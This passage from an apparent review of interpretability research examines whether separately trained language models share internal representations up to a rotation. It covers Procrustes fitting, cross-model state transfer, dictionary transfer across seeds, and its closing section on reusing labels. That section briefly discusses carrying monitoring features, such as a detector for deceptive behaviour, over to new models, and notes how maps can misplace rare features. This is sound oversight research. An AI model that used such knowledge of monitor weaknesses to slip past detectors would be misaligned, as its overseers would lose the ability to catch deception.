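Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights, is one possible explanation for why separately trained models might share a basis up to a rotation. Suppose one weight writes a feature with strength c and another reads it with strength 1/c. The feature has the same effect for any c, but the penalty is c² + 1/c², which rises from its minimum of 2 at c = 1 to 4.25 at c = 2, so training favours c = 1. Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds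 its input without any nonlinear steps. With weight decay, the best solutions for a given data sample differ only by a rotation. Without it, two runs almost surely have a CKA similarity below 1, and more data doesn't bring it to 1.

They also show, in a simplified model, that two training objectives can produce the same ranking of distances but different distances. This may be one reason language models agree better with one another than with vision models. The proofs cover very simple systems, and several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

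*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves a stronger result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by matching the representations of paired views. If each pair consists of two observations of one scene, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a single rotation. For other kinds of pairs, the theorem only limits how far the representations can be misaligned. Next-token prediction pairs parts of a single document, which LeCun treats as poor views, so for ordinary language models the theorem bounds the misalignment but doesn't guarantee an exact rotation. Researchers can measure how close real models come to an exact rotation by fitting rotations between their representations.

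### Fitting the rotation

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be one model's states on a set of texts, and y₁, y₂ and so on the other model's states on the same texts, after subtracting each model's mean. The Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ|yᵢ − Rxᵢ|² = Σ|yᵢ|² + Σ|xᵢ|² − 2 Σ yᵢ · Rxᵢ

The first two terms don't depend on R, because R preserves lengths, so the task is to maximise the last sum.

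1. Compute the matrix M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The sum to maximise is then the trace of RᵀM, which is the total of its diagonal entries.
2. Use the singular value decomposition to write M as PSTᵀ, where P and T are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
3. The trace equals S₁Z₁₁ + S₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = TᵀRᵀP.
4. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = PTᵀ.

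This example uses two pairs of states and skips subtracting the means to keep the numbers simple. The first model has (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The first pair differs by a rotation of 90 degrees and the second by 45, so no rotation fits both. M has the rows (0, −1) and (4, 1). In two dimensions, the tangent of the best angle is the lower-left entry minus the upper-right entry, divided by the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is 5/1. The best rotation is therefore 78.7 degrees, with a total squared error of 0.80, compared with 1.00 for a 90-degree rotation.

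The answer is closer to 90 degrees because the vectors in the first pair are longer. In a large model, the fit likewise depends mostly on directions along which the states vary a lot, so a rare feature with small values has little influence on it.

### One model using another's state

A good geometric fit doesn't guarantee that a model can use a translated state. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested this on factual recall. Given "The capital of Germany is", a recipient model answers "Berlin". They replaced the recipient's state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", which they had rotated and scaled. The transfer worked if the recipient then answered "Paris".

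The map for a donor state z is

mapped state = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient, and s is the ratio of the recipient's overall spread to the donor's. For models of different widths, R is a rectangular version of a rotation. The researchers fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the two layers on separate validation facts, and tested on subjects that they had used for neither purpose. In all, they had 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair of models they used only facts that both could recall.

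They tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters:

| State put into the recipient | Median success | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own state for the new subject | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's state, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control for each pair, such as a random or shuffled rotation | not given | 0.6–2.2% |

The right comparison is with the recipient's own state, because swapping one state can't remove every trace of Germany from the model. The rotation preserves about three quarters of the effect achieved with the recipient's own state. The average is about 42% for the nine pairs within a family and about 40% for the eleven pairs across families, so the result doesn't depend on the models sharing a developer and a training recipe.

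More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch as well as rotate, and a small trained network were each significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in eleven. The choice of scale also mattered. Choosing s to minimise the squared error makes the mapped states too short whenever the fit is imperfect. In the two-vector example, this method gives s = 1.02, while matching the spreads gives 1.10. The least-squares scale did worse than the spread-matching scale in 13 of the 20 pairs and better in none.

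Chaining two rotations, from model A to B and then from B to C, also preserved a median of 99% of the success of the direct map from A to C. Exact rotated copies would have to behave this way, but separately fitted maps could easily accumulate errors. A map that used only 256 principal components from each model, the directions along which its states vary most, preserved a median of 74% of the full map's success. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so much of what the models share for this task fits in a fairly small subspace. The remaining quarter of the success depends on directions with less variation.

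Cheng and colleagues also used donor states to recover 18% of what they call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. If the donor's state identifies the subject without already containing the answer, this result supports their view that recall can fail because the recipient represents the subject poorly.

*Plato's Key* is the best evidence so far that a rotation can map one large language model's internal states to states that another can use. But it covers only one kind of state, at the last token of a subject that both models have learned about. It doesn't show that the same rotation would also map a direction for deception or for refusing a request.

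### Nine seeds of one small model

Transferring a whole dictionary is a harder test. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia-70m model and applied it to eight others that differed only in seed. Without a rotation, the autoencoder reconstructed activations worse than guessing their mean at every site from the third layer onwards. A rotation fitted to a batch of activations restored explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

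McCann also checked whether each dictionary entry was active on the same tokens in both models.

| Measure on Pythia-70m | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of an entry's activity | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Entries with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The correlations are the relevant measure of whether labels carry over between models. If one model were a perfect rotated copy of the other, every entry would have a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.44 means that an entry's activity in one model accounts for about 19% of the variance of its activity in the other. McCann describes the rotation as capturing most of the difference between seeds, leaving a smaller non-rotational part. That description fits the reconstruction scores but seems to overstate how well the rotation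 matches individual features.

A second set of tests used tiny 64-dimensional transformers trained on brackets. Five models shared frozen input and output weights, and another five shared no weights. In both groups, moving a dictionary directly from one model to another failed inside the models, but a rotation restored explained variance to at least 0.96. Freezing the input and output weights therefore doesn't fix the coordinates in between.

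It does seem to fix some of the directions. McCann measured how far each rotation was from the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A random rotation in 64 dimensions would be about 11.3 away, and those in the frozen group were between 9.4 and 10.7 away. Leaving about 7 to 20 directions in place and scrambling the rest would produce the same distances.

Steering also depended on shared weights. In the frozen group, a vector for bracket depth worked unchanged in the other models, presumably because the shared output weights read depth along a fixed direction. A second vector needed about four times the dose, and a third did damage at doses that had no effect in its own model. In Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, all three vectors tested changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in another seed as in their own.

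McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the Pythia results use KL divergence, which measures only how much the output probabilities change. It can't show whether a vector for positive sentiment made the text negative or incoherent. The vectors also weren't rotated, so these results show that moving a steering vector directly is unsafe, but not that rotating it first would make it work.

The last test compared two checkpoints of one Pythia model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of training. At layer 3, a dictionary moved from one checkpoint to the other had an explained variance of −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, compared with 0.91 at its own checkpoint. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, about half that expected for models trained from separate seeds. This means the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version was 0.72, which corresponds to an angle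 of about 44 degrees. McCann notes that this is a single comparison at one layer.

### Problems with the random-rotation account

McCann concludes that the models' bases differ by a uniformly random rotation, but one of the paper's own measurements is hard to reconcile with this. Before any rotation, at least 99% of the dictionary directions in Pythia's intermediate layers had a cosine above 0.5 with a direction in another seed's dictionary, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

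If the models' features differed by a random rotation, their dictionary directions should differ by the same rotation. The nearest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16 with a given direction. The encoder and the dictionary directions belong to the same coordinates, and rotating a model turns its reading and writing vectors together. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the dictionary directions line up while the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

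More likely, the matching directions come from the autoencoders and not from the models. If every autoencoder started from the same random directions and many entries barely moved during training, the dictionaries would match in raw coordinates whatever the models had learned. As noted earlier, a dictionary that barely moves can still score well on common evaluations. Repeating the comparison with a different random start for each autoencoder would settle this.

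The reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. On the bracket models, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations but no linguistic or bracket features. The autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance, nearly as much as the 98% to 99% it reached on real activations from another model after rotation. A high score may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which the two models' activations vary most.

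Activations may not determine the whole rotation, which also weakens the evidence that the rotations are random. Suppose a model's states are three-dimensional but all lie along one axis. The data determine where that axis maps in the other model, but the remaining plane can turn by any angle without changing the fit. If Pythia's 512-dimensional states used only 50 dimensions, the data would leave 106,491 of the rotation's 130,816 free parameters undetermined, or 81%. Those parameters would depend on the fitting software or on noise, and most of the matrix would look random whatever the models had in common.

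Real activations rarely have exactly zero variance in a direction, so this is a matter of degree, but McCann does describe the states at the first site as extremely low-rank. The two statistical checks can't distinguish between the possibilities. Most rotations unrelated to the identity are almost the same distance from it, and their eigenvalues, which describe the angles by which they turn different planes, are spread evenly. A random reordering of the coordinates would give similar results, but McCann rules that out separately because the best reordering was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than the identity was.

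Better checks would fit the rotation only in directions with substantial variance, then test whether a rotation fitted at one layer works at the next, since an exact rotated copy needs the same rotation in every layer. McCann fits a new rotation at each site, so the results don't show that one change of basis makes the seeds the same model, though the seeds may well share much of their geometry.

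### Aligning more than two models

Aligning 12 models pair by pair requires 66 rotations. In *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) instead fit one rotation per model into a common space. They average the rotated states of all the models, refit each rotation to that average, and repeat. Applying one model's rotation and then the inverse of another's translates states from the first model to the second. Translating through other models gives the same result as translating directly, and adding a thirteenth model requires one new rotation instead of twelve.

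In tests on image classifiers, adding a model this way worked slightly better than fitting a separate rotation to each of the others, and refitting the whole common space worked better still. The common space also helped with two models that had little in common because they were trained on mostly different images. Rotating one directly onto the other worked badly, but translation through the common space improved steadily as Achara and colleagues added ordinary models to the set.

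Methods that stretch the space matched items across models better than a pure rotation did, so the researchers added a small shared correction after the rotations. This has a drawback for grounding, because the correction is nonlinear and a label that depends on it no longer belongs to a single direction in the original model.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) fits the rotations to behaviour instead of similarity. After rotating two models' states, the method swaps only a chosen group of coordinates, such as those for a count, and adjusts both rotations until each model behaves as if its count had changed. Grant reports that rotations trained on only one model's behaviour work poorly for interventions on the other, so a map from an old model to a new one should be tested inside the new one. Most of Grant's models are small networks trained on counting tasks, so the approach still needs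 testing on the features people want to monitor.

Dictionaries trained jointly on several models don't need a rotation. The crosscoder described earlier can be trained on activations from two separately trained models on the same texts, even if their widths differ, because an entry's two directions can have different numbers of coordinates. The entries can also be used to test whether the models differ only by a rotation. If they do, two entries that are 30 degrees apart in one model must be 30 degrees apart in the other. As noted earlier, a feature that looks exclusive to one model may not be.

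### Word directions in open models

The J-lens gives another way to compare separately trained models, because its directions have matching labels across models. Elie, using an AI agent to run most of the experiments, compared the directions for 4,096 common tokens in several open models. Different models, compared at the same relative depth, had a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7, while two fits of the lens to the same model had a CKA of about 0.997.

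Chance can't account for those scores. Elie found that a layer's 4,096 directions use about 200 to 600 effective dimensions, and the formula for shuffled texts gives a chance score of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 for that range. But a rotation would give a score of 1, and noise in the fits is far too small to explain why the scores fall short of that. The word directions are arranged in recognisably similar ways across the models, but no rotation can make the arrangements identical.

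This doesn't contradict *Plato's Key*. A rotation can move "France" to the right region without matching every token's direction. The J-lens vectors also make up a small part of a state, and they describe a layer's effect on the output, not the states themselves. Elie's result suggests that a label moved by rotation will end up near the right direction, and that someone should adjust the direction afterwards.

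### What a shared geometry would save

Even if models shared a common geometry, a developer would still have to choose matching layers, run both models on the same texts, and compute a map for each new model. This takes little computation, because the rotation comes from a single matrix decomposition. Pairing the last token of each subject, as Cheng and colleagues did, also works when the tokenizers differ.

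Any saving would come from reusing the labels, which take far more work to produce. The map carries each feature's reading and writing vectors over to the new model, so the feature can keep its label. Thresholds still need resetting, and the map can't supply directions for features that only the new model has.

McCann's results suggest roughly how many labels would carry over from one model to another. If a label were kept only when its entry's activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.5, 15% to 51% of the entries would pass, depending on the layer. These figures come from small models with identical architectures and the same training data. The share might be lower for models from different developers, or higher for larger models if capable models really are more alike. McCann leaves models above 10 billion parameters to be tested, and *Plato's Key* covers that range only for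 factual recall.

Partial transfer can still be useful. McCann cites work by Alan Chen and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps with an offset to transfer a small language model's dictionary to a larger model. They then trained the larger model's dictionary from that starting point, which saved substantial computation. Labels could be reused in a similar way, with the old description treated as a first draft and kept or replaced after new tests.

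Tests of the map between two models should concentrate on rare features. Procrustes fits the directions with the most variance, so a map can have a high average score and still misplace a feature that is active on one text in a million. To move a detector for deceptive behaviour to a new model, a developer should include examples of that behaviour in the paired texts and hold some out of the fitting. The developer should then check that the moved direction is active on the held-out examples and that editing it changes the new model's behaviour.
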